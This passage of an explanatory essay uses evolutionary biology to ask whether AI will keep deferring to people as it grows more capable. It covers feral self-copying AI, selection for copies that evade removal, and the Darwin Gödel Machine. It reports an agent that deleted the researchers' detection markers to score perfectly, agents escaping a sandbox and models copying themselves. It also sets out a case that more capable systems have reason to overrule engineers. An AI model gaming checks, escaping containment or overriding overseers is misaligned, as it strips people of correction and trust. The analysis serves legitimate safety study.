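Here C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of a gene. For a mother and child, r is one half. Suppose a mother who cares for her child has one fewer child later, but the care lets the present child have three more children. Then rB is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the C of 1, so genes for this kind of care spread. If the care led to only one extra grandchild, rB would be 0.5 and the genes would become rarer.

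The lower the relatedness, the more good the help must do:

| Helper and recipient | Relatedness | Benefit needed to outweigh a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two exact copies of an AI model | 1 | More than 1 |
| Mother and child | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| Aunt and niece | 1/4 | More than 4 |
| First cousins | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| AI and human | 0 | No benefit is enough |

An AI shares no inherited variants with the people it helps, so the left side of Hamilton's rule (relatedness times benefit) is zero even if the AI saves a million lives. Kin selection therefore wouldn't favour helping people at any cost to the AI, however small. Hendrycks adds that kin selection, if it worked on AIs, would make them favour one another. He points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we wouldn't like AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

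An AI could still care about people. Hamilton's rule applies to help that leaves the helper with fewer offspring. If people copy the AIs that look after them best, caring brings an AI more copies, so there is no loss to make up. This is selective breeding, and it lasts only while people control the copying. Developers could also train an AI to care without waiting for selection to favour it. But if caring AIs then had to compete freely with indifferent ones, even a small reproductive disadvantage from caring would make them rarer.

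LeCun makes a more hopeful argument from parental instincts. They evolved because they helped the parents' own young, yet they also lead people and many other animals to protect helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A woman may get up at night to feed an orphaned kitten, for example. So care can extend to creatures that selection never favoured helping, and care that an AI learned from human writing might do the same. But care doesn't extend reliably, since people dote on dogs and eat pigs, which are about as clever. People also make decisions for the animals they love, such as having their cats neutered.

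### What a baby can't make its mother do

Even a mother and her child have interests that only partly overlap, as Robert Trivers showed in 1974. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours her moving on to the next child once that would leave her with more surviving offspring. But each child is fully related to itself and only half related to a full sibling, so selection favours children who demand more than their mother is ready to give.

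Suppose another month of nursing would raise a baby's chance of survival by 3 percentage points and lower a future sibling's by 4. The mother does better to stop, because the sibling would lose more than the baby would gain. The baby does better to continue, because the sibling's loss counts only half as much to it, or 2 points. Trivers used this reasoning to explain why young mammals protest so much when their mothers wean them. If the next child will have a different father, the loss counts for only a quarter, and the conflict should be worse.

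When a mother and her baby want different things, the mother usually gets her way because she is bigger and controls the milk. She gets information she wants from the baby's cry, then decides how to respond. She'll feed a hungry baby at three in the morning, but she'll also hold it down for an injection while it screams. Babies have a lot of influence over their mothers, but they lack the kind of control that matters for deference, because they can't make a mother stop doing something she is sure is good for them.

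Maternal care is also conditional. A commenter under the TechSpot article points out that some mothers abandon their children, for instance when their own lives are in danger. In many species this is normal when food is short, and Hamilton's rule predicts it, because the same care then harms the mother more and helps her young less. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objects that maternal instinct isn't automatic, and that mothers often learn to bond with their infants. Female rats that have never given birth, for example, tend to avoid pups at first, but most start caring for them after about a week in their company. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because something that animals partly learn might be easier to train than a fixed instinct that took millions of years to evolve.

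### Trade between unequal partners

Animals also help others that aren't their relatives, if the others are likely to return the favour. Vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that found nothing, and may need the same help a few nights later. In the simplest models, helping pays if

wb > c

where c is the cost of helping now, b is the value of the favour in return, and w is the chance of getting it. People also help strangers in order to earn a good reputation, which brings help from others.

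Hendrycks argues that reciprocity can keep AIs cooperating with people only while people have something to offer. Suppose that doing a favour takes 1 unit of an AI's resources, that people return favours 90% of the time, and that their help is worth 5 units. The AI then gets back 4.5 units on average, more than it gave up. Once it can do nearly everything people did for it, the same help may be worth only 0.5 units. The average return is then 0.45 units, less than the favour takes. He notes that people cooperate with each other all the time but rarely with ravens, and expects that AIs will likewise cooperate with each other and leave people out.

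Economists answer this with the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 10 machines, while a person can write one report or inspect one machine. The AI gives up 10 reports for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the AI gives the person five reports in exchange for an inspection, both of them gain, although the AI is better at both jobs. People therefore don't have to be better than AIs at anything to be worth trading with.

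That is correct, but the pay might not cover a person's food, and the AI might gain more by taking the land and electricity that the person uses. Horses could still pull carts after people invented the tractor, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

Laws could make taking things less attractive than trading for them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein analysed this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. *From Conflict to Coexistence* explains their finding that, without credible institutions, humans and a powerful AI are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026)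 reaches a similar conclusion about a capable AI with long-term goals. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would lose valuable trade if they fought.

The best reply to Hendrycks combines this with reputation. The strongest AI today may expect a stronger one next year, which gives it a reason to support a general rule that the strong keep their bargains with the weak, since it will soon need that rule itself. If AIs and humans live under the same property law, an AI that robs humans weakens the law that protects its own property. This incentive could last long after human labour has lost its economic value. But it depends on AIs seeing their treatment of humans as a precedent for how they treat each other. They might instead exclude humans from their agreements, as people have excluded cows from theirs for thousands of years without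 weakening the promises they make to one another.

An AI with legal rights would also be free to refuse human requests. We expect a trading partner to keep its side of a bargain, but not to accept correction, let alone shut down on request. Salib and Goldstein's proposal might bring peace but make AI somewhat less deferential to humans.

### Whether babies are the only model

Some parasites control animals much cleverer than they are, so Hinton's claim that we have only one model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one isn't right. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that can reproduce sexually only in cats, makes infected mice and rats less afraid of the smell of cats. A fungus with no brain makes ants climb a plant and clamp their jaws on it, then grows out of their heads and scatters its spores.

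The cuckoo comes closest to Hinton's example because it takes over parental care. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size. Nick Davies and his colleagues found in 1998 that the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a nest of hungry warblers, which makes the foster parents bring more food. The chick directs a more capable adult's feeding behaviour, and the adult gains nothing from it.

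These cases aren't encouraging for people who hope to control a superintelligence. Each parasite exploits a specific weakness in its host, which it found through a long evolutionary history. Hosts also evolve defences. Many reed warblers recognise and throw out odd-looking eggs, and cuckoos have evolved eggs that look more like the warblers' own. A superintelligence wouldn't need thousands of generations to notice that someone was manipulating it. The mother is a better model in this respect, because she can understand exactly how her baby affects her and not mind.

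In more ordinary cases, people direct others who are cleverer than they are. Presidents give orders to physicists, and shareholders can dismiss a brilliant chief executive. LeCun similarly predicts that scientists will direct AI systems much as a professor directs doctoral students. Even if the systems are better at research, he says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), "we will still be their boss". Such deference is real and common, but the difference in intelligence between a president and a physicist is small, and the president can rely on laws, police and the physicist's salary. LeCun also says that doctoral students are meant to become independent eventually.

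### How people treat less intelligent species

The relationship between humans and other animals is the closest thing we have to a test of this view across a large gap in intelligence. Stuart Russell used it to describe the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. About 10 million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now depend on humans for their survival. Russell asks whether humans can keep their power and independence in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

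Rangers guard mountain gorillas, vets treat them and tourists pay to see them, and their numbers have risen since the 1980s to just over 1,000. This shows that the stronger sometimes look after the weaker. But people decided how much forest the gorillas could keep, and could change their minds. Chickens have done worse, although there are far more of them. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that we consider ourselves more intelligent than chickens and so don't think they deserve rights.

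*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a more modest claim, based on evolutionary biology and game theory. It argues that powerful agents often end up cooperating with, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that an AI with the wrong goals would probably do some of each. It would be much less likely to subjugate or exterminate humans. This may be right about agents that are roughly equal in power, but being ignored can be fatal to a much weaker agent. For example, builders pave over the insects in a motorway's path, though hardly anyone hates those insects.

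The gorilla comparison also has a weakness, because gorillas had no say in what humans would be like. They didn't choose which early humans had children, test them for kindness to gorillas or write the books they learned from, whereas AI developers can do something like all three. So the comparison is a good reason not to expect kindness from intelligence alone, but it is a much weaker guide to how an intelligence that people have shaped on purpose would behave.

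### Whether intelligence brings kindness

Some people think a superintelligence would be kind even if nobody designed it to be. In their 2010 paper *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman examined three ways this might happen. An AI might treat people well because it benefits from doing so, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake.

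They argue that an AI would be kind for its own benefit only if people could reward and punish it, which they may not be able to do if it is much more intelligent than they are. The other two routes are unlikely without deliberate design. An AI with a different goal has a reason not to start valuing human welfare for its own sake, because it would then be less likely to achieve its current goal. Hinton relies on the same reasoning when he says that a mother would keep her maternal instinct, but it applies to any goal the AI starts with, good or bad.

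In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) responds to a talk in which Fox used horses to show how little the weak can count on the strong. Cannon points out that the animal rights movement is growing, so people may yet treat animals better. He also doubts that anything with one rigid goal would deserve to be called superintelligent, since human minds have competing goals that change with the circumstances. These are fair points about what could happen, but he agrees with Fox that developers shouldn't count on kindness to emerge by itself.

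The philosopher Peter Singer has described moral progress as an expanding circle, in which people came to care about their families, then their tribes, then other nations. If reasoning drives this expansion, a better reasoner might extend the circle further. Hendrycks replies that this would protect humans only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an AI that knew them would act on them. Someone who was 80% confident of each, and thought they were independent, should be only about 51% confident of all three. The last century's record is also mixed, because the animal rights movement grew alongside factory farming.

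The assumption that moral truths are good for humans gets the least attention of the three, and it may be the weakest. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, imagines a superintelligence that can take the perspective of every other creature. He doubts that it would favour humans in particular, and finds it unclear why it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on living as they are. An AI that felt a chicken's suffering as clearly as a person's might well side with the chickens. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, questions whether moral knowledge would lead to action. He expects that a superintelligence with goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, even if it were good at making moral judgements.

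If all these doubts were wrong, the AI would be very wise and kind, but it still might not defer to people. It would listen to their objections and then do what was right.

### Living as one organism

Another hope is that humans and AI will need each other so much that it will stop mattering who serves whom. LeCun expects AI to live in symbiosis with people and take its goals from them, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*. The word "symbiosis" is less reassuring in biology than in ordinary speech, because biologists use it for any close association between species, including parasitic ones such as that of a tapeworm and its host.

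The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that as people and AI come to depend on each other more, the two could start to function as a single individual, with selection acting on the whole. Something like this happened in the major transitions of evolution, such as the origin of many-celled bodies. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that in these transitions the parts lost the ability to reproduce on their own.

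Humans and AI are still a long way from this. For selection to act on the pair, the two would have to reproduce together, as a mother's egg carries her mitochondria (the structures that release energy in cells) into her child. At present people change assistants whenever they like, and developers replace models many times in a human generation. If every family had its own AI and each child inherited a copy, families whose AI helped them raise more children would become more common, and so would their AIs. This would tie the AI's success to the family's, but selection would favour AIs that increased the number of children, whether or not they did as the parents asked.

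In the earlier transitions, conflict between the parts fell because the parts lost most of their ability to act independently. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that probably had thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have 37, and genes in the cell's nucleus encode most of the proteins they need. Skin cells divide for the good of the body and leave no descendants after it dies, while cells that multiply independently are cancerous. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers usually eat them.

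This pattern doesn't show which part of a human-AI individual would end up in the mitochondria's position. It could be the AI, if people kept control over what it learned and how it was copied, or the people, if AIs came to decide where people lived, what they worked on and how many children they had. Mitochondria are indispensable, and cells keep them supplied with fuel but also break down the ones that work badly.

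## Who controls which AIs are copied

Cells control how many mitochondria they contain, and so far people have similar control over how many copies of an AI system exist. Nearly everyone who has written about evolution and AI thinks losing that control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich expect selection by people to keep AI docile, but they agree that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and copied themselves without human control.

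Hendrycks thinks competition between companies already amounts to natural selection, while Boudry sees no blind selection among today's systems. In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry took the intermediate position that people still do most of the selecting, but that AI research is moving towards a point where they might not.

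### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS, Müller and colleagues discuss AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. This doesn't require a whole model to copy itself. Researchers already evolve prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, by generating many versions, keeping those that get the best answers and varying them again. The Brighter Side of News article *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes another of the paper's examples, AutoML-Zero, in which short programs made of basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

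In what the paper calls breeder scenarios, people decide what counts as success and control the copying. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody decides, and variants become more common simply because they persist, spread or take resources from others. Müller and colleagues argue that this reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Some cases fall in between. For example, Human Progress points out that house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam freely and choose their own mates.

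An evolving population could do great damage without being intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far more complex than itself. The three researchers therefore think the ability to evolve may be a more important milestone than human-level intelligence. They accept that AI hasn't reached that ability. People still supply the electricity and repairs, and companies' rules limit how far AI systems can evolve on their own.

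### Why imperfect control can breed resistance

When an antibiotic kills nearly all the bacteria in a patient, the next population descends from the ones it couldn't kill. Müller and colleagues expect that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will similarly select most strongly for the ability to escape that control.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running, and 100 of them happen to be good at hiding. A security sweep deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The survivors then copy themselves until there are a million again.

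| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| After regrowth | 952,400 | 47,600 | 4.8% |
| After a second sweep | 950 | 23,800 | 96% |

If the population grew back, a third sweep would remove only about half of it. This can happen even if none of the copies wants to hide.

The result depends heavily on when the sweeps begin. If they begin when only 1,000 copies exist, probably none would be hidden, and the first sweep would leave about one copy. Removing every copy gets much harder later. As Boudry notes in Quillette, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. Smallpox infected only humans and gave them an obvious rash, while a copy of an AI could look like any other program on a rented computer.

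AI might also adapt faster than bacteria, which have to wait for a useful mutation or pick up a gene from another bacterium. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) points out that an AI could design the change it needs. But defenders can also design changes, and they can study an AI's code once they have caught a copy.

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about antibiotic resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, shortly after the drug became available. In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, Stewart (2023) compares Fleming's position with that of people who worry about AI today and finds that Fleming had more reliable feedback. He knew that anyone could grow resistant bacteria in a laboratory by giving them too little penicillin. Nobody has watched a feral AI population adapt to a serious attempt to remove it, so the comparison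 relies on general reasoning about selection.

### Boudry's objections

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics. He thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. But he argues that the three researchers exaggerate how near this is. PNAS published his letter and their reply in July 2026.

#### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues argue that open-weight models have weakened central control. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download, change and run it. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming.

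In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his letter, Boudry answers that many selectors are very different from none. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan. He adds that breeders who want different things are less likely to end up with a single selfish type.

Breeders with different goals can still select for the same trait. Dog breeders wanted different sizes and coats, but few of them kept dogs that bit their owners, so most breeds became gentle. People who modify AI models may also share a preference. A novelist, a programmer and a fraudster want very different work from a model, but each may be annoyed when it refuses a request. If most people who modify models remove the refusals, models in general will refuse less, even though nobody planned it.

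Müller and colleagues also point out that selection happens in several stages. A company may select for docility, then platforms select for engagement or for getting past filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that people with bad intentions are breeders too. An AI bred for fraud does harm because of human intentions, much as cigarettes do harm because tobacco companies made them addictive.

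He is right about who would be to blame, but that offers little reassurance about what might happen next. Someone who breeds an agent to avoid detection and removal gives it the traits a feral population would need. If the police arrest the fraudster and the agent's copies keep running and copying themselves, the population will have become feral without a long period of blind selection.

A commenter under Boudry's essay makes a better case for optimism. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, so they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might similarly keep much of the docility that its developers gave it. How long that docility lasted would depend on whether docile copies were easier to remove than others, and a copy that shuts down when asked would be very easy to remove.

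#### Rare failures and the "Wuhan moment"

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 jobs. A developer who tests it on 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give it 10 million jobs, it will fail about 100 times. Boudry answers that animal breeders have always judged by outward traits too. That is true, but an AI system, unlike an animal, could copy itself onto many computers before its first failure.

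In their PNAS paper, the three researchers also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI for its whole existence. The researchers replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that scientists had known the possible routes to a new pandemic beforehand and that stricter regulation could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

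Software can spread without any evolutionary history, though his point about that history is a good one for viruses. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers and disrupted thousands of them, a large part of the internet at the time. Morris wrote the program, so it had not evolved. An AI population could start the same way and begin to evolve afterwards.

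#### Precaution

Müller and colleagues argue that people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry cites nuclear power and vaccines as cases in which caution did harm. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of blood clots, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. But he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and longtime critic of the precautionary principle, allows for an "anti-catastrophe principle" when a risk is terrible and irreversible.

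Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on who is right about precaution. A ban would also deprive few people of anything they need. Open-weight models are a harder case. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Taken literally, that would stop developers from publishing model parameters. Published parameters let outsiders study a model and make it harder for a few companies to control AI. Centralised control would also give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

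#### Arms races without a winner

As a fallback, Boudry argues that feral AI would be a nuisance rather than the end of the world. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Computer viruses and worms, which he calls a decades-long natural experiment in self-spreading software, haven't brought down the internet. He expects docile AIs to hunt the feral ones.

The record of computer viruses since the 1980s mostly shows that human defenders can keep up with human attackers. It is weaker evidence that humans could control AIs that evolve. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, but generally in ways their programmers planned. Thomas Ray, an ecologist who built one of the first digital ecosystems, wrote in 1991 that viruses and worms can copy themselves but, fortunately, can't evolve.

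An arms race can also do terrible damage without a final winner. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, most of them died within a few years. The virus then became somewhat milder and the rabbits more resistant, as one would expect from Boudry's argument, and the rabbits survived. Parasites sometimes drive a host species extinct, especially if they can also live on other species. A fungus that infects many amphibian species has probably helped drive dozens of them extinct.

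The comparison therefore depends on whether feral AI would need people. At present it would, because people run the power stations and make the chips, so copies that ruined the economy would tend to destroy themselves too. But selection can favor copies that spread quickly even if they later destroy what they depend on, and such copies could do a lot of damage before their dependence on people stopped them. Boudry's docile defenders would also have to remain docile while they became good enough to catch their opponents.

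### Who sets the fitness test

Two computer experiments show the difference between selection with and without a breeder. In Tierra, which Ray built around 1990, no person chose which programs reproduced. Ray started with an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions (Ray, 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Copies competed for memory and processing time, and occasional errors made them differ.

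Ray did set the conditions the programs ran under. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, a "time slicer" divided processing time evenly among the programs, and a "reaper" removed the oldest programs or those that made the most errors. But Ray says in *Tierra* that the only clear fitness criterion he imposed was the ability to replicate.

Parasites soon appeared. They were only about 45 instructions long because they had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. If copying time depends only on length, a parasite of 45 instructions makes 16 copies in the time its ancestor needs for nine. Some hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Ray had designed none of this. He worried that evolving code might escape and be hard to eradicate, so he ran everything on a simulated computer, which meant the programs were only data on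 the real one.

Tierra is good evidence that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without anyone wanting it. It is much weaker evidence that such software would keep getting more capable, because evolution in Tierra eventually stopped producing anything new.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI research is edging towards an ecosystem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with one simple programming agent built on an existing language model, and repeated these steps:

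1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of standard programming tasks.
4. If it works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a benchmark called SWE-bench, up from 20% for the original. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the agents had, for example, given themselves better tools for editing files and learned to make several attempts and choose the best.

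Boudry is right that this is breeding, because people chose the tasks and the agents couldn't change the rules for picking parents. Unlike animals in ordinary breeding, the agents proposed the variations, but a breeder who controls selection can still reject those variations.

People who control the test can still fail to get the behaviour they want. Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, described a side experiment that rewarded agents for no longer pretending to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretence. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that a general version of this problem occurs in a mathematical model. If the test measures the wrong thing, an agent that tries more variants reaches the wrong behaviour faster, while its measured performance keeps improving.

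Harris suggests basing AI reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, because AIs could deceive human judges. That would remove one opportunity for deception, but Sakana's agent fooled an automatic check. An objective test for deference would also be hard to write.

Newer systems give agents more control over variation. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. These agents would take over selection only if they could also change the test or get themselves copied without passing it.

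### Copying outside the laboratory

AI companies now use AI to write much of the code for its successors, as Anthropic does with Claude. The AI's code introduces variation, and the people who accept or reject it select among the variants. Their review contributes to the covariance in the Price equation only if they treat some variants differently from others, which an engineer who approves every change does not do. The share of AI-written changes that people reject, and their reasons, would therefore be better evidence about human control than the share of code that AI writes.

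The developer of an open-weight model loses control of selection once it publishes the parameters. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's computers, but a developer can't withdraw copies that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Those strangers can retrain a model, add small sets of new parameters called adapters, or merge two models into one. The resulting models inherit differences from the models they were made from, so open-weight models already form family trees. Still, a person usually decides to make and share each version, which means Boudry's comparison with many breeders fits so far.

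Something closer to an ecosystem appeared in 2025, when some ChatGPT users became convinced that they had awakened a hidden personality in it. They posted prompts and other texts online that could bring out a similar persona, and others pasted these into their own chats. The writer Adele Lopez, who collected examples, called such personas parasitic. People did all the copying, but no developer had designed the texts to spread. As with a chain letter, a text that led readers to share it would reach more people, whether or not it did them any good.

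The evidence for this comes mostly from online posts, and similar personas may have appeared mainly because of the model's training rather than copied prompts. The history of the model itself is clearer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in early 2026. Users' attachment delayed the removal, but OpenAI made the final decision.

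Müller and colleagues point out that AI models have also copied themselves in tests, sometimes without being explicitly told to. They accept that this ability didn't come from evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped the environment meant to contain them, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on sandboxes. But for evolution to follow, escaped agents would also have to leave copies that differed in inherited ways, and some kinds would have to leave more copies than others.

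### What would show that selection had left human hands

The two sides mostly agree about these facts, and disagree about how much they matter. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in regulation until somebody makes it measurable. Existing rules mostly ask what a model can do and what people use it for. Rana and Singh would also ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They propose checking for five properties:

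- **Copying:** the system can start new instances of itself without a person.
- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions.
- **Variation:** the system can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself.
- **Selection:** rewards, sales, engagement or success at evading removal affect which versions last.
- **Access:** the system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

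The proposed rules would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, like a breeder's pedigrees. They would also set firm limits, including a ban on agents that acquire cloud computers by themselves, and would require developers to test whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

The list is a sensible start, but ordinary products may already have many of the properties on it. An office assistant that remembers past work, edits its own notes, uses a browser and competes for customers lacks only the ability to copy itself. The list identifies systems that could evolve but not who selects among them, and Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property would be too much.

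Under the stricter test in *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, computers could evolve to replace humans only if they learned to replicate completely without human help and kept getting better at it. That may be right about replacing humanity, but the test is too strict as a warning sign, because AIs could still need people after people had lost control over which AIs are copied. Rats, for example, live on food that people grow, but people don't control which rats breed.

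One way to test whether people control selection is to change what they reward and see whether the population changes to match. A moth breeder who starts choosing dark moths instead of pale ones soon gets darker moths. If developers, users and cloud companies all began to favour AIs that accept shutdown, but such AIs kept getting rarer, something other than these groups' choices would be determining which AIs were copied.

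Epidemiologists' methods could help with escaped AIs, mainly by tracking how many new copies each unauthorised copy makes before someone removes it. If a copy makes another every 10 days and defenders remove it after five, it leaves half a copy on average, and the population dies out. If they take 20 days, it leaves two, and the population grows. If the number stayed above one despite serious efforts at removal, people would have lost control of the copying. Selection for escape would have begun if the survivors of each sweep were also harder to find and their copies inherited the traits that made them harder to find.

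Nothing described so far comes close to meeting all of these tests. But records of descent come from developers who follow the rules, and a feral population of AIs would have none. The earliest evidence would probably come from a cloud company that found programs running on accounts that no one claimed.

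## Whether deference lasts as ability grows

People could decide exactly which AIs to copy and still lose control if breeding AI for ability also made it less willing to accept correction. Müller and colleagues think this is a serious danger, but Boudry does not.

Müller and colleagues argue that farm animals are a misleading precedent. Farmers bred them for milk, meat or wool, and producing more milk doesn't make a cow better at escaping. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders chose traits that left people in control of the animals' reproduction, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode that control. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the three researchers describe selecting for cognitive ability as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

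Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation doesn't come with ability.

### Means and willingness

Greater ability could weaken human control by giving a system more means to resist people, or by making it less willing to accept their corrections. Having more means to resist doesn't in itself reduce deference. A cow that learned to open gates but stayed in its field when told to would be deferring for the first time, because the gate had previously kept it in. But a farmer who had relied on the gate would now depend on the cow's willingness to stay, and might know very little about how willing it was.

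Selection could also make AI systems less willing to defer without giving them any drive to dominate, because deferring leads to worse results more often as a system improves. Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. A waterworks AI, for example, might disagree with its engineers 100 times a year. If both are equally good at judging faults, the engineers are right in 50 cases, and a system that always obeys does as well as one that never obeys. If the AI improves until the engineers are right in only five cases, obeying gives the worse result in the other 95. Customers who compare results would then have a growing reason to prefer systems that don't obey, even though the five cases where the engineers are right might include the one where the AI is disastrously wrong.

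Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to walk forward when a car is coming, because the dog can see the car and its owner can't. The dog seldom has to refuse, because it knows more than its owner about only one narrow matter. An AI that knew more than its owner about nearly everything would have reason to refuse far more often.

### What breeding did to animals' brains

Breeders did pay some attention to control. According to Human Progress, they select ruthlessly against aggression in dogs, and people usually put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. The HUN-REN centre itself says that thousands of years of breeding made animals more controllable. Part of the objection remains, because breeders never had to keep control of something cleverer than themselves. As The NESS notes, nobody has bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans.

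Domestication may even have made animals less intelligent. Lesch, Kotrschal and colleagues (2022), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis may help explain brain-size reduction during domestication*, note that domestic animals typically have smaller brains for their size than their wild ancestors. If tameness and a smaller brain have the same cause, selecting for intelligence might undo tameness, which would support Müller and colleagues. *Body Cognition and Self-Domestication in Human Evolution* provides some evidence for a shared cause. It reports that domestication particularly shrinks the limbic structures, parts of the brain involved in emotion, and suggests that this makes animals less aggressive.

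But the traditional explanation for domesticated animals' smaller brains has little to do with obedience. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* describes the long-standing view that animals need less brain tissue once people feed them and protect them from predators. If so, brains should grow again in animals that go wild, and Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023) found that they do in mink, in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*. A breeder might then be able to select for intelligence without losing tameness. However, *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* warns that measurements from recent breeds may not reflect what happened during domestication itself.

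A smaller brain doesn't always mean worse problem-solving. In 2010 Lars Lewejohann and colleagues found that domestic guinea pigs, which have smaller brains than their wild relatives, learned their way around a water maze at least as well. A difference between dogs and wolves is more relevant to deference. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and colleagues let both learn to get at food, then made the task impossible. The dogs soon looked round at the person behind them, while the hand-raised wolves mostly kept trying.

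Someone who wanted an animal to finish jobs alone would choose a wolf over a dog. AI developers often reward the same persistence, because customers want agents that can work for days without asking for help. Still, shepherds have bred dogs for both independence and obedience. A border collie has to anticipate sheep on its own and also lie down at a whistle from across a valley. Shepherds can see whether a dog obeys, so they can easily avoid breeding from disobedient ones.

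### How far a chess engine resembles a general agent

A chess engine can only take in a position and return a legal move. However strong it becomes, it can't edit its own files or talk its owner out of switching it off. Its obedience is not evidence of deference, because it has no way to disobey.

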